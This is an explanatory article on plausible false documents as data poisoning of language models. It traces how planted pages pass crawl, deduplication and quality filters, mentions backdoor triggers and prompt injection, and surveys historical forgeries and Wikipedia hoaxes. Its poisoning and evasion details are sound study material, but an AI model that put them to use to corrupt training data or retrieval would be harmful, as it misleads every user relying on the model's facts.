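# Plausible false documents as data poisoning: from forged papers to the training data of language models

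## What a plausible false document is, and how one reaches a language model

A plausible false document is a text that looks like a reliable source but contains a deliberate falsehood. It may be a forged letter, an invented encyclopedia entry or a news report with one figure changed. Most of its content is usually true, because the true parts lead readers to accept the false one. People have long planted such texts in archives, newspapers and reference works, and until recently they wrote them for human readers.

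People who plant false documents can now also target large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns from an enormous collection of text, called its training corpus, most of which usually comes from the public web. Many chatbots also fetch web pages while answering a question, a practice called retrieval. A false page can therefore affect a model during training, months before anyone asks it a question, or through retrieval, while it is answering one.

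Data poisoning means adding or changing data so that a system that learns from it, or looks things up in it, behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "poisoning" only for the training stage and calls control over the pages a system reads at run time "resource control". The wider sense suits planted documents better, since the same web page can enter a model's training data and be read at run time.

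### From junk to subtle falsehood

Bad text can be graded by how much a checker must know to reject it. Gibberish, such as random characters, requires no knowledge, because a program can reject it by counting letters and symbols. Spam consists of real words, but its repetition and stock sales phrases make it almost as easy to detect. Both can be called junk, meaning text that a reader or a simple filter can recognise as worthless.

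A crude falsehood is fluent but obviously wrong. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatty web comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, which a checker can reject with a little general knowledge. A true text with one altered fact is much harder to catch, because the checker has to know that particular fact or look it up, and nothing in the prose shows which fact was altered. A slanted selection of true facts is the hardest to catch. For example, a company history might list every award and leave out the fraud conviction, and checking each sentence would find no error. Such a text is a borderline case under the definition, because it gives a false overall impression without making a false statement.

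The definition also requires intent, and much of the false text on the web is unintentional. People make honest mistakes, and language models hallucinate, producing fluent falsehoods that nobody planned. Developers who train new models on the output of old ones can pass those falsehoods on. A misprint and a planted error may be identical, and training treats them the same way. They can be told apart, if at all, by their pattern. Honest errors tend to be scattered, while someone planting an error picks one fact, repeats the same wrong value in many places and rewrites the text until it gets past the checks. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) points out that the fresh corpora developers use to update models mix verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation, so it is seldom possible to tell from a single false page whether the falsehood was deliberate.

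### The training route

Suppose that a stranger publishes two web pages about gold. One is a 900-word encyclopedia-style article. It correctly lists the metal's density, melting point and uses in electronics, but it gives the atomic number as 78, which is platinum's, instead of 79. (Churina and colleagues use this pair of numbers as a test item.) The other page repeats "buy gold cheap gold best gold price" several hundred times, with dollar signs in between.

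Both pages first have to get into a crawl, which a program called a crawler makes by following links from page to page and saving what it finds. Many corpora start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive that anyone may use free of charge, even commercially (*CORTEX*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the later steps with counts. Its web corpus began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Crawling involves no judgement of content, so both gold pages can enter, but the stranger cannot make the crawler visit.

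The next step is text extraction. A saved page is computer code that includes menus, footers and advertising, and an extraction tool tries to keep only the main text. The article easily passes this step, and the keyword page probably does too if its keywords are in the body of the page.

Simple rules then roughly filter the pages. The *Olmo 3* team dropped pages if their addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, if they were too short or too long, if they had too many symbols or too few letters, or if they contained heavy repetition or common spam phrases. The keyword page fails several of these tests, but the article is on a new site with no bad record and passes them all.

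The developers then check each page's language. A small classifier estimates how likely the page is to be in English, and they discard pages that score below a threshold. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that its English-language predecessor, FineWeb, used a threshold of 0.65, which about 40% of all documents met. Graf and colleagues describe another rule that requires a page to contain at least two "stop words", which are very common words such as "the" and "of". This rule can exclude a bare string of keywords, but ordinary prose meets it within a sentence or two. Together, the simple rules and the language check cut the *Olmo 3* collection by 84.6%.

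Software removes duplicates in stages. To remove exact copies, it computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. In *Olmo 3*, this reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026), a newer corpus, reports a steeper fall, from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. A second pass finds near-copies, such as the same article under two different headers, and a third removes long passages that recur across the collection. Pasting the spam or the gold article onto a thousand sites therefore achieves very little, and a planter who wants many copies in the corpus has to reword each one.

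To remove near-copies, the *Olmo 3* team split its collection into 32 batches and kept only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies within a batch. If someone copied a correct article, changed one digit, and both versions landed in the same batch, this rule would discard the correct version if the false one was crawled later.

The quality filter comes last. It is a rule or classifier that removes poor text by its form, usually without checking its facts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common method, in which developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, score every page by its likeness to the good set, and keep the highest-scoring pages. The choice of good documents varies. For *Olmo 3* they were mainly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus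 of educational pages, a language model graded sample pages out of five, and the classifier learned to imitate the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reprint the grading instructions in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* Pages earn points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and likeness to a textbook, and no point depends on whether the text is true. The two researchers also found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style, under instructions to keep its facts, tends to raise its score.

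Such a classifier favours pages like the gold article, and the wrong digit does not lower its score. This step may even make the article appear more often in the training data, because the *Olmo 3* team repeated its highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the final mix. The keyword page would rank at the bottom if it got this far.

Some filters do consider factual accuracy. The filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) scores each document for "factual accuracy" along with coherence, grammar and several other qualities, and the classifier in *Gaperon* (2025) was trained on ratings that included accuracy. Such a model presumably relies on what it learned in training, so it might well mark down an article that gives gold the atomic number of platinum. It is less likely to catch a wrong population for a small town or a wrong date for a minor treaty, and those facts are also easier to falsify. Churina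 and colleagues hold that filtering in general targets spam and toxicity and was never designed to catch plausible contradictions of fact.

Even a well-written page may not reach the training data. About one in twenty-six of the documents that entered the *Olmo 3* pipeline remained before the final selection, and how often planted text survives such a pipeline has to be measured.

The wrong number takes effect during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in the corpus. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that text a little more probable. A page with "atomic number 78" makes the model slightly more likely to predict 78 in that context, and every page with 79 shifts it back towards 79. The parameters contain no record of which page contributed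 what. Developers sometimes repeat the process on newer raw text, called continued pretraining, and a false page can enter there as well.

After pretraining comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests with good answers, turning a predictor of text into an assistant. There are far fewer examples than pages in the pretraining corpus, and people check some of them by hand, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz observe, whereas nobody could check a pretraining corpus that way. Instruction tuning mainly teaches the model how to answer. It does not review each fact the model has learned, so it will not necessarily correct a wrong atomic number for gold.

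### The retrieval route

A false document can also reach a model through retrieval, which skips all of this. When a user asks a chatbot for the atomic number of gold, for example, the software turns the question into a search query, and a search engine or an index of private documents returns a ranked list. The software adds passages from the top few results to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, along with the user's question. The model then uses both to write an answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that this design lets a developer change the information a system draws on without retraining the model. An outsider can also change that information by publishing a page that ranks high enough in the search results.

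Ranking is the main obstacle on this route. The gold article competes with thousands of correct pages and would probably never surface. A page faces little competition in a data void, a subject that hardly anyone has written about. If a false page does surface, the model may still have learned the right number in training, and its answer then depends on how strongly the retrieved passage influences it compared with what it has learned. Keyword spam began as a way to climb search rankings, and search engines have long worked to demote it.

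Planted pages can also carry hidden commands for the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A plausible false document needs no commands, because it works by supplying a false claim that the system passes on as it would a true one.

A false page can affect answers through retrieval as soon as the search engine has indexed it. Reaching a model through training takes at least months. The web crawls used to train *Olmo 3*, a model from late 2025, stopped at the end of 2024, and its separate copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. A false page that went up in January 2025 could not have reached that model through its web corpus. The lag can be shorter, as with *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a model from spring 2026 that was trained on crawls up to October 2025.

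A false document's influence lasts longer through training than through retrieval. Once a retrieved page disappears or drops in the rankings, it stops influencing new answers, though copies on other sites or in stored indexes may still do so. Deleting a page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. It also doesn't keep the page out of future models, because old crawls stay in use. *CuraWeb*, for example, draws on Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013.

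Repair is also easy in retrieval, where an operator can block a site the same day, although the planter can put up another. Graf and colleagues warn that a poisoned pretraining corpus may require retraining the model from scratch. Researchers are developing methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, to remove the influence of chosen training documents from a finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact methods retrain from the start or from a saved checkpoint, while approximate methods adjust the parameters directly and give weaker guarantees. Both require someone to identify the false documents first.

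### What the planter wants, and how to measure it

The gold article is an attempt at belief manipulation, which is poisoning that makes a model favour a false or slanted claim for every user, with no special cue. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. A backdoored model might answer 79 unless a user's question includes some odd string of letters, and so pass any ordinary test. An attacker may also want to degrade a model generally, to make it less useful or discredit its maker. These aims can overlap, since a backdoor may make a model write nonsense whenever the trigger appears. Plausible false documents suit belief manipulation best, because they need only a claim that reads naturally, without a strange trigger that might look out of place.

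"Belief" is a loose word for a property of a program, and Churina and colleagues give it a definition that can be computed. They take a prompt with two rival answers, one true and one false, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

If a model gives 79 a probability of 0.6 and 78 a probability of 0.2, the natural logarithm of the first minus that of the second is about 1.1, and the model counts as holding the correct belief. If the probabilities are swapped, the result is −1.1 and the belief has flipped. The measure can detect a shift before the wrong number appears in an answer.

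The poison rate is the share of training text that is poisoned, and Graf and colleagues measure it in tokens. The same number of poisoned documents can produce very different poison rates, depending on the size of the corpus. A hundred reworded gold articles of 1,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens. That is about 0.000002% of a corpus the size of the one behind *Olmo 3*, which has nearly six trillion tokens, but 1% of a ten-million-token collection for continued pretraining.

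Churina and colleagues use a similar term, "poison ratio", for the share of false statements in a small corpus that contains only statements about the chosen facts. A ratio of 50% therefore means that half of all the statements in the corpus are false.

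## Forgeries and planted errors before the web, 1930s to 1980s

People who planted false documents before the web used similar methods. They kept most of the text true and gave it a form that readers already trusted, such as a private letter or an encyclopedia entry. When the source would have aroused suspicion, they delivered the text through someone who seemed to have no stake in it. To reach a wide audience, they relied on other people to repeat it.

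### Operation Mincemeat, 1943

In the spring of 1943 the Allies were close to victory in North Africa, and Sicily was the obvious next target. *Deathly Deception* (Smyth, 2010) recounts, from files that had recently become available, how British intelligence tried to make the German high command expect a landing in Greece instead. Officers obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died after eating rat poison, and dressed it as a fictitious Major William Martin of the Royal Marines. A submarine crew put the body into the sea off Huelva, in southern Spain, with a briefcase of papers chained to it. Spain was neutral, but many of its officials were friendly to Germany, and the planners expected them to let German agents see the papers, which the Germans would then think they had stolen.

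The planners decided that letters between senior commanders would be more impressive than military plans in the briefcase, according to The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler*. The main letter was from Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, to General Sir Harold Alexander in North Africa. Nye wrote it himself, opening with "My Dear Alex", so the tone was right, as Spyscape's *Operation Mincemeat* notes. Amid gossip about medals and an appointment, he mentioned reinforcements for the divisions he said would land at Kalamata and Cape Araxos, both in Greece.

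Nye also wrote that the commanders had considered a pretended attack on Sicily as cover for the Greek landing, but that Sicily was already the cover for another operation, Brimstone (History of War's *Operation Mincemeat* summarises the passage). A German officer who believed this would dismiss real signs of preparations against Sicily as part of the pretence. Nye called the Greek landing "Husky", the true code name for the invasion of Sicily. If German intelligence picked up the word elsewhere, it would seem to confirm the letter.

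Major Martin also carried a second letter, from Lord Louis Mountbatten, the chief of Combined Operations, to Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham, to explain why he was delivering Nye's letter by hand. In the text on a web page of SMU, a university in Texas, Mountbatten says that some of Nye's remarks were too sensitive to send by signal. He praises Martin's work on landing barges and his judgement about Dieppe, a real and disastrous raid of the previous summer. He ends by asking for Martin back after the assault, perhaps with some sardines, a joke that the planners hoped would suggest Sardinia as the target of Brimstone.

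The body also carried what Ewen Montagu, the naval intelligence officer who ran the operation, called "pocket litter". The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* lists theatre ticket stubs, letters from a father and a fiancée, a tailor's complaint about late payment and a receipt for an engagement ring. Their only purpose was to make Martin seem real. His name would also pass a check, because the Navy List contained several officers called W. Martin.

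To find out whether anyone had read the letters, the British planners had left a single eyelash in one of them. When the Spanish authorities returned the briefcase, the seals looked intact, but the eyelash was gone and the fibres of the paper showed that someone had folded it more than once. By then, codebreakers at Bletchley Park had read a German message warning of a landing in the Balkans. Admiral Karl Dönitz, head of the German navy, recorded on 14 May that Hitler took the captured letter as confirmation that the attacks would fall mainly on Sardinia and the Peloponnese. The German command moved an armoured division from France to Greece and reinforced Sardinia. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

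Intercepted signals and Dönitz's notes are unusually direct evidence that a forgery worked, but they do not show how many troops moved because of the letters. Mincemeat was part of a wider deception, Operation Barclay, in which the Allies also invented an army in the eastern Mediterranean, and Hitler was already worried about the Balkans when the body washed ashore.

### The AIDS campaign, 1983 to 1992

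Operation Mincemeat had to convince a few commanders for about ten weeks. The KGB, the Soviet security service, later tried to persuade newspaper readers around the world that the United States had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. The KGB called such covert propaganda "active measures".

The story that AIDS came from American biological weapons research first appeared in print in July 1983, in a letter to *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi that the KGB had reputedly set up to spread disinformation. The letter was sent from New York and attributed to an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". *Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013) reprints a long passage from it. The writer mixed true and false statements about the history of American biological weapons. It was true that the US Army had run its biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick, in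 Maryland, until 1969, and that the Centers for Disease Control had a laboratory for dangerous viruses. The writer then claimed that scientists from the Centers had collected unknown viruses in Zaire and Nigeria under a Pentagon contract, and that AIDS was the result. Phrases such as "fairly safe to conclude" and "most likely" made the accusation sound like a cautious scientific judgement.

Researchers had linked AIDS to a virus only two months earlier, and its origin was an open question, so the subject was close to a data void. The letter still did not produce the reaction its planters wanted, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), and about two years passed before anyone built a new campaign on it.

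The revival is better documented. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent a telegram to the Bulgarian security service asking for help in spreading the story. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in a Bulgarian archive and published it with Douglas Selvage in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The KGB told the Bulgarians that newspapers in developing countries, "in particular India", had already reported facts pointing to the Pentagon. Those "facts" came from the *Patriot* letter. This is circular citation, in which a source repeats a false claim and is then cited as evidence for it. The KGB was very probably citing its own invention, but the telegram is the earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign, and the KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers.

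On 30 October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article by Valentin Zapevalov that openly relied on the *Patriot* letter, so a Soviet reader saw an Indian newspaper quoting an American scientist. In December the same weekly interviewed a Soviet virologist who said the virus might be artificial. Later that month John Seale, a London specialist in venereal disease, began to say that the virus might be man-made, and on 26 December Moscow Radio told English-speaking listeners that a British doctor had concluded as much. Seale was hardly independent of the Soviet articles. In a letter published in August 1986, which Geissler and Sprinkle quote, he wrote that they had led him to take the idea seriously. He added that the virus might equally have come from a Soviet laboratory.

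By October 1986 a cartoon caption in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's daily paper, credited the claim to "some Western researchers". The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) reproduced the cartoon on its cover. Each time the claim was passed on, a more respectable name replaced the last one. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected with the newspaper, has since used the same practice on the web.

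The original letter was hard to check. In November 1986 a reporter for *The Times of India* asked the editor of *Patriot* for a copy. The editor offered to search the files, which he said would take about ten days, but never produced a copy. *The Sunday Telegraph* reported that *Patriot* had never printed the letter. Geissler and Sprinkle eventually worked from a copy with a handwritten date that the US embassy in New Delhi had obtained. Meanwhile the claim kept spreading through articles that cited the letter or one another.

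The story still lacked a scientific argument until Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, supplied one. With his wife Lilli, also a scientist, and the chemist Ronald Dehmlow, he wrote "AIDS: Its Nature and Origin", which ran to 52 pages according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Segal knew of no natural process that could combine HTLV-I, a human virus, with visna, a sheep virus, so he argued that someone had spliced them. A brochure titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA" contained the study and circulated at the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, in August and September 1986.

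Many African journalists and politicians welcomed the story that the AIDS virus originated in America. Western scientists were saying, correctly, that the virus had come from African primates, and many Africans heard this as an attempt to blame them for the disease. By 1986, newspapers in Nairobi, Lagos, Dakar and other cities had carried the story, according to the history website Bunk. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the CBS Evening News without asking the US government for a reply. Leading Soviet virologists were openly rejecting the claim while their country's press promoted it.

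Under American pressure, Soviet officials disavowed the accusation in late 1987. In 1992 the Russian foreign intelligence service, the KGB's successor, acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign. As late as February 2018, the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Segal's thesis in an article about American military bases.

### The dispute over the Stasi

Historians agree that the KGB promoted the story, but they disagree about the role of the Stasi, the East German security service. After German reunification, two former Stasi officers claimed that their service had steered the campaign. One of them, Günter Bohnsack, gave its code name as "Infektion", and *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Boghardt, 2009) popularized that name. Selvage and Nehring found no trace of that name in the files. The Stasi had registered the operation as "Denver"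 in July 1986, and Bohnsack's office was not directly involved.

Geissler and Sprinkle doubt much more than the name. They found no Stasi document that mentioned the story before 1986, and by then newspapers in several countries had printed it. In their view, Segal worked on his own, Stasi officers had trouble keeping track of him, and some senior officers feared he would embarrass a state that wanted other countries to take its science seriously. They call the officers' later boasts "disinformation squared", or disinformation about disinformation.

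In a 2014 book, Selvage and Nehring replied that the Stasi had directed Segal, or at least used him, with or without his knowledge, to spread the claim. They can point to a September 1986 plan in which the Stasi promised the Bulgarians a "scientific study", clearly Segal's, and a 1987 telegram in which the KGB credited East German colleagues with helping since 1985. The Stasi also had one or both of the Segals on file as "contact persons", a category that did not require them to know who they were dealing with. In *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019), Geissler and Sprinkle held to their view. They accept that three officers in one section tried to promote the story, but describe the attempt as late and inept. They also report that in 2017 a German appeal court found their earlier analysis persuasive in a filmmaker's suit over Selvage and Nehring's suggestion that the Stasi had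 helped pay for his documentary.

Much of the disagreement is over how far to trust what intelligence officers told foreign colleagues about their own successes. Better records may never turn up, because about 90% of the files of the Stasi's foreign branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990. The KGB telegram is probably the strongest evidence of Stasi involvement, since the KGB had less reason than the Stasi to exaggerate the Stasi's role. But even if the Stasi helped distribute the brochure, it may not have directed its author. Selvage and Nehring themselves write that neither service's documents establish how far, if at all, the Stasi influenced Segal's research.

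### Did the AIDS story change what people believed?

The evidence for the campaign's effects is weak. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that its story about AIDS originating at Fort Detrick had spread widely, but this was a claim about publication, made by the people responsible for it. Selvage's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, in The MIT Press Reader, points to South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister came to believe various AIDS conspiracy theories they found on the internet. By one estimate, the resulting delay in treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. But the Fort Detrick story was only one of those theories, and nobody can say what share of the deaths, if any, it caused.

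Researchers have also linked belief in AIDS conspiracies with risky sex and missed treatment in the United States and South Africa. This is a correlation, and the beliefs had sources other than the KGB. In 1983, some gay Americans were accusing their government of making the virus. Many Black Americans had reason to distrust public health officials, who had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study. Isolating the KGB's contribution would have required comparing people who had heard its story with similar people who had not.

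Selvage and Nehring propose a partial solution. They say the KGB took over existing rumours and popularised one detail, the name of the laboratory, so a later conspiracy theory that mentions Fort Detrick probably owes something to the KGB. This clue is useful but unreliable, because Fort Detrick was the best-known site of American biological weapons research and a conspiracy theorist could have thought of it independently.

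### Traps for copyists

Makers of maps and reference books avoid that ambiguity by planting invented details that nobody else would think of. Correct facts are the same for everyone, so a rival who copies a map can claim to have surveyed the same roads, but two mapmakers are very unlikely to invent the same town.

In the 1930s Otto G. Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the General Drafting Company, which made road maps for Esso petrol stations, invented a town called "Agloe" by mixing their initials. They put it at a dirt-road junction in the Catskill Mountains of New York. Agloe later appeared on a map by a competitor, Rand McNally. In the usual account, Rand McNally was accused of copying and replied that the place existed. Someone had seen the name on an Esso map and built the Agloe General Store at the junction, and the name had then entered the county's records, so circular citation had made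 the false entry partly true.

The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has an entry on page 1,850 for a person its editors invented, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel. It describes her as a fountain designer who turned to photography and became known for her pictures of rural American mailboxes. She was born in Bangs, Ohio, a real place, and died at 31 in an explosion while working for *Combustibles* magazine. Language Hat's *Esquivalience, or Releasing Giant Turtles* quotes these details from a 2005 *New Yorker* article. Anyone who read the entry would see the joke, but the editors could expect very few people to read it.

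People use an encyclopedia to look up subjects they have already heard of, and nobody had heard of Mountweazel. Random checks would not help much either. In a work of 50,000 entries, an inspector who checked 500 at random would have a one in a hundred chance of picking the false one. Even then, the inspector might not recognise it as false, because finding no other mention of a minor photographer proves little. Nothing else in the book contradicts the entry, and the thousands of accurate entries around it give readers a reason to trust it. Someone who copies the whole work is even less likely to notice, because people copy to avoid doing the research.

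Such traps don't always catch anyone. Word Smarts, a website about language, finds no evidence that anybody used the Mountweazel entry for serious research. But a later invention by the editors of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official duties, turned up on Dictionary.com. World Wide Words quotes a 2009 *Guardian* article about suspicions that Royal Mail had used the same device, hiding false entries in its postcode data. The article said that such an entry "effectively poisons the database" for anyone using it without a licence.

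## Hoaxes on Wikipedia and in journals, 1996 to 2022

The KGB needed a friendly newspaper to print its AIDS story, and the editors who invented Lillian Mountweazel controlled the encyclopedia they put her in. Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, lets strangers write and edit its entries, and volunteers do most of the checking after publication. The Signpost (2013), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reported that the site's list contained 198 of the largest hoaxes caught by January 2013, and suggested that fabrication might be spreading even as cruder vandalism declined.

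### How quickly editors catch hoaxes

Lists of famous hoaxes don't show how a typical one fares. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as suspected hoaxes and then deleted after discussion. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers had "patrolled" new articles, looking at each one and either approving it or flagging a problem. They reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

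Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour of the patroller's visit and 92% within a day, but detection then slowed sharply. It took a month to reach 96%, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, though 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. Even a hoax that is quickly removed can survive in a copy if someone copies the page first, and researchers later proposed timing false edits to coincide with the snapshots of Wikipedia that go into training corpora.

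These figures make the editors look better at catching hoaxes than they are. They include only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, and some hoaxes last much longer than the study could have observed. In August 2020 editors deleted an article on *Mustelodon*, a prehistoric mammal that never existed, after 14 years and 9 months, a record at the time according to The Signpost (2020). Kumar and colleagues also left out false facts in otherwise true articles, because Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single sentence as a hoax. An article like the one that gives gold the wrong atomic number would not appear in their data, and nobody knows how long such errors usually last.

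### What the survivors had in common

The researchers called a hoax successful if it passed patrol, lasted at least a month and drew at least five views a day. They found 301 such hoaxes and compared them with hoaxes that failed at patrol and with legitimate articles created on the same days.

| | Legitimate articles | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
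| Average share of plain text, without links, references or other formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Median number of links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Title already mentioned elsewhere on Wikipedia | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author registered within the previous hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

The successful hoaxes were long and looked like Wikipedia articles. Editors sometimes flagged real articles as hoaxes when the articles lacked the usual formatting.

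Some hoaxers also seem to have mentioned their subjects elsewhere on Wikipedia before creating the articles. Although the subjects were invented, 40% of the successful hoaxes had at least one earlier mention. Many of these were accidental, because the researchers counted any matching string of words. More suspiciously, in 24% of successful hoaxes the first mention was less than an hour old when the article appeared, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles. Users who had not logged in wrote 19% of the first mentions of legitimate articles but 45% of those of successful hoaxes, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves.

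To find out what fools ordinary readers, the researchers showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a successful hoax, and asked which was the hoax. The raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, could not search the web or follow links. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in these pairs. The hoaxes that people found hardest to spot were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. Raters also often mistook a clumsy entry on DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, for a hoax, and only 31% of judgements about it were right.

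A classifier got 86% of the same pairs right. It had information that the raters did not, including the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the title, and how densely the articles linked from each page were linked to one another. When the researchers restricted it to the page's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than chance. This drop was expected because they had matched the real and false articles on appearance, but it shows that the classifier's success depended on the other information. A training-corpus filter that scores only a page's text largely lacks that information, as the raters did. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) still described detecting hoaxes from article content as a research gap.

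### The Bicholim Conflict, 2007 to 2012

In July 2007 someone added an article to the English Wikipedia about an undeclared war between colonial Portugal and India's Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. The war was invented, though Portugal, the Maratha people and Bicholim, a place in Goa, are real. The article eventually ran to about 4,500 words. Morris reports in *After a half-decade, massive Wikipedia hoax finally exposed* that in September it became a "good article", a rating editors had given to less than 1% of the English edition.

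In October its main author applied for "featured" status, the highest rating, and conceded in the application that the war "doesn't have more than a few chapters in literature based on it". This gave reviewers an innocent explanation for the thin sources. They rejected the article because it relied too heavily on a few weak works, and Now I Know's *The Bicholim Conflict* adds that the footnotes were a mess. The reviewers were judging how well the author had used the sources, and nobody seems to have checked whether the works existed.

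A user called ShelfSkewed looked up the article's sources in December 2012. One of the main ones, *Mistrust Between States*, was supposedly published by Oxford University Press in 1996, but ShelfSkewed found no trace of it in the library catalogue WorldCat, on the publisher's site or among second-hand booksellers. Every web page about the war led back to the Wikipedia article. Six other editors agreed to delete the article. By then other sites had copied it, as Wikipedia's licence allows, and Morris found it still online at New World Encyclopedia and for sale as a printed book for $20.

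The subject's obscurity helped the Bicholim Conflict hoax as much as the invented books did. As with the Lillian Mountweazel entry, nothing in print contradicted the article, because no historian had written that the conflict did not happen.

### The Zhemao articles, 2010 to 2022

A contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia who used the name Zhemao produced a much larger hoax. She created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, writing several million words of invented history, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. She started in 2010 with false stories about Heshen, a real and famously corrupt Qing dynasty official, and turned to Russian history in 2012. Her best-known invention was a huge silver mine at Kashin, a real town in the old principality of Tver. In her account, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked there, and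 the rulers of Tver and Moscow, who were real rivals, fought over it for generations.

Zhemao's sources were hard for Chinese readers to check, because many were in Russian or did not exist. For example, she cited a Chinese translation of a real 29-volume history of Russia, but nobody had published that translation. Other editors generally checked articles for references and plagiarism, and assumed in good faith that an obscure book supported the sentence that cited it. She also claimed to have a degree in Russian history and a diplomat father, and used at least four other accounts to vouch for her work.

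The articles also supported one another. A reader who doubted the mine could click through to articles on the wars over it and the nobles and engineers involved. TechTheLead's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Was Caught Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia* quotes a veteran editor who said the entries formed "a system that can exist on its own". Kumar and colleagues had found that hoaxers had trouble fitting an invented subject into Wikipedia's network of links, and Zhemao avoided this problem by inventing the linked subjects too. Her long editing record would probably have made her hoaxes difficult for their classifier to detect.

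Yifan, a fantasy novelist looking for ideas, exposed Zhemao's hoax in June 2022. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had shorter articles on the same subjects or none at all, even though the subjects came from Russian history. A footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Zhemao then apologised and said she was a housewife with a high-school education. She had made up most of the later entries to fill gaps left by the first ones, and had been reluctant to delete so much work.

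Editors removed most of her articles within weeks but warned that false material might remain in other entries and on other platforms. The first version of Sixth Tone's report treated the real town of Kashin as fictional, and its reporters learned from a Russian news site that the town existed.

### A false name becomes its own evidence

Falsehoods on Wikipedia can also gain support through circular citation. In February 2009, when Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added an eleventh forename, "Wilhelm", to the ten in his Wikipedia entry. The Local quotes the user's later explanation that he had wondered whether anyone would notice one more.

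*Bild*, a mass-circulation daily, printed the false name on its front page. Spiegel Online, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and others also copied it, according to Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*. A Wikipedia editor then removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. Another editor restored it and cited a Spiegel Online report, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009). Spiegel Online had taken the name from Wikipedia.

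The second editor may have acted in good faith. Wikipedia asks for published sources, and a major news site normally qualifies. The name looked even better supported because several outlets had printed it, but they had all copied the same edit. Spiegel Online later admitted "insufficient research" and blamed time pressure, according to iMediaEthics.

The Guttenberg loop was short because the prankster confessed, but another lasted nearly six years. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, added to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a private joke. Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark* records that the name spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. When the story came out in May 2014, an editor on the coati article's discussion page asked others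 not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. This test rules out circular citation because a source older than the edit cannot have copied it, but it only works if someone knows when the false claim first appeared. Another user replied that people on the internet now called coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so the name belonged in the article, much as the town of Agloe had acquired a real general store.

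### Hoax papers in journals

At academic journals, unlike on Wikipedia, editors and often outside experts read a paper before it is published. Hoaxers have tested these checks with very different kinds of paper, and the results are easy to confuse.

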